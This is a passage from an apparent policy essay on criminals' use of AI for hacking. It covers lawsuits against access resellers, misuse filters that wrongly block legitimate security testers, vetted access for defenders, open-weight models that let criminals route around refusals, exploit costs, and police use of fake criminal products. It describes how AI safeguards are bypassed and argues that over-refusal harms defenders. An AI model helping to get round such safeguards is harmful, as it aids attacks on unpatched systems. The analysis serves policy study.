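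AI companies can also sue resellers. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it accused of using stolen keys to sell access to its AI services, and got a court order to seize one of the group's websites. The booter results suggest that a seizure alone won't keep a reseller offline for long. But resellers of mainstream models all depend on a few AI companies, a weakness most booters don't share. Among booters, the closest equivalent to these companies was Webstresser, which supplied attacks to smaller services. Several other booters disappeared around the time police closed it.

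### Defenders need the same abilities

A security tester and a criminal may both ask an agent to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. The tester has permission to attack the system, but the two requests may look the same, and anyone can claim to be a tester.

If 9,500 legitimate users and 500 criminals ask for exploits (again, invented numbers), a filter that stops 90% of the criminals and wrongly stops 5% of the legitimate users will block 450 criminals and 475 legitimate users. Just over half of the people it blocks will have done nothing wrong, even though it misjudges few users overall.

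AI companies can reduce the effect on defenders by placing fewer restrictions on those they have vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. Vetting is probably easiest to pass for someone at a large security company, who can provide a contract and proof of employment. It may be much harder for a student, or for a volunteer who maintains a small open-source component, even though criminals may attack that component too. Stricter vetting keeps out more criminals, but also more of these students and volunteers.

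Restricted release also depends on keeping the model secure. One criminal's failed attempts to access an unreleased Claude model are mildly reassuring, but they are weak evidence about whether a government could succeed.

### Open-weight models put a time limit on all of this

By late 2026, anyone who could rent a large server could run GLM-5.3, which, with the right setup, had outdone GPT-5.5 at exploiting known flaws. For them, advice from June 2025 was badly out of date. A member of the elite forum XSS had told others then that running a model at home would never give them even 1% of what commercial models offered.

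The best closed models have since improved too, so criminals who use open-weight models are still behind. If cyber capabilities double every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February, a model six months behind the leader has about 40% of its capability. But criminals only need a model that can attack systems whose owners haven't installed the patches. Once an open-weight model can do that reliably, a refusal by Claude does little more than make them switch models.

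Running a large model still takes expensive hardware, which most criminals would have to rent. This gives hosting companies some control, as they had over booters. That control may have little effect, because MaxiDed, a host that tolerated abuse, charged at most 54% more than ordinary hosts. If the same premium applied to servers for AI, an exploit that cost $116 with GLM-5.3 would cost at most about $180. Stricter hosting companies could make open-weight models less convenient for criminals, but are unlikely to make them unaffordable.

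Open-weight models also have lawful uses that a ban would harm. Hughes and colleagues, for example, used one to sort forum posts because it kept sensitive data on their own computers. A ban on new releases also wouldn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

Hughes and colleagues are therefore right that imperfect friction can limit scale, but the effect is likely to be temporary for the strongest abilities. The benefit of this delay depends on how many flaws defenders fix in that time and how quickly everyone else installs the patches.

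### Should police sell fake criminal AI?

Dupont and colleagues propose flooding forums with bogus products as part of a wider effort to undermine trust in criminal AI. Police could also damage sellers' reputations and plant stories about criminals who got caught because they used AI. These measures would exploit the trouble buyers already have telling working products from scams.

Around the December 2022 seizures of booter sites, the National Crime Agency ran fake booter sites that warned people after they had registered. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest mostly disappeared after about a week. Vu and colleagues found that HackForums members were more worried about arrest than five years earlier, but couldn't separate the effect of the fake sites from that of the arrests, seizures and adverts.

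The operation against LockBit used true information to damage trust. According to Trend Micro, the operation revealed that LockBit had kept stolen data after victims paid to have it deleted. LockBit's main representative couldn't easily reassure the group's partners because forums had banned him.

Spreading false information carries more risk. Vu and colleagues note that police-run criminal services raise questions about entrapment and about the harm the operation itself causes. An advert for a fake hacking agent might attract a curious teenager who would never have looked for one. Invented stories could make people doubt genuine police warnings. Fake products could also help the best established sellers, because buyers who can't trust newcomers have more reason to stay with sellers they know. Police would avoid some of these problems by buying criminal AI products and publishing the names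 of those that don't work.

Even a very successful campaign of this kind would miss most of the AI that criminals use. A buyer who gives up on criminal chatbots can still open an account with Anthropic or OpenAI.
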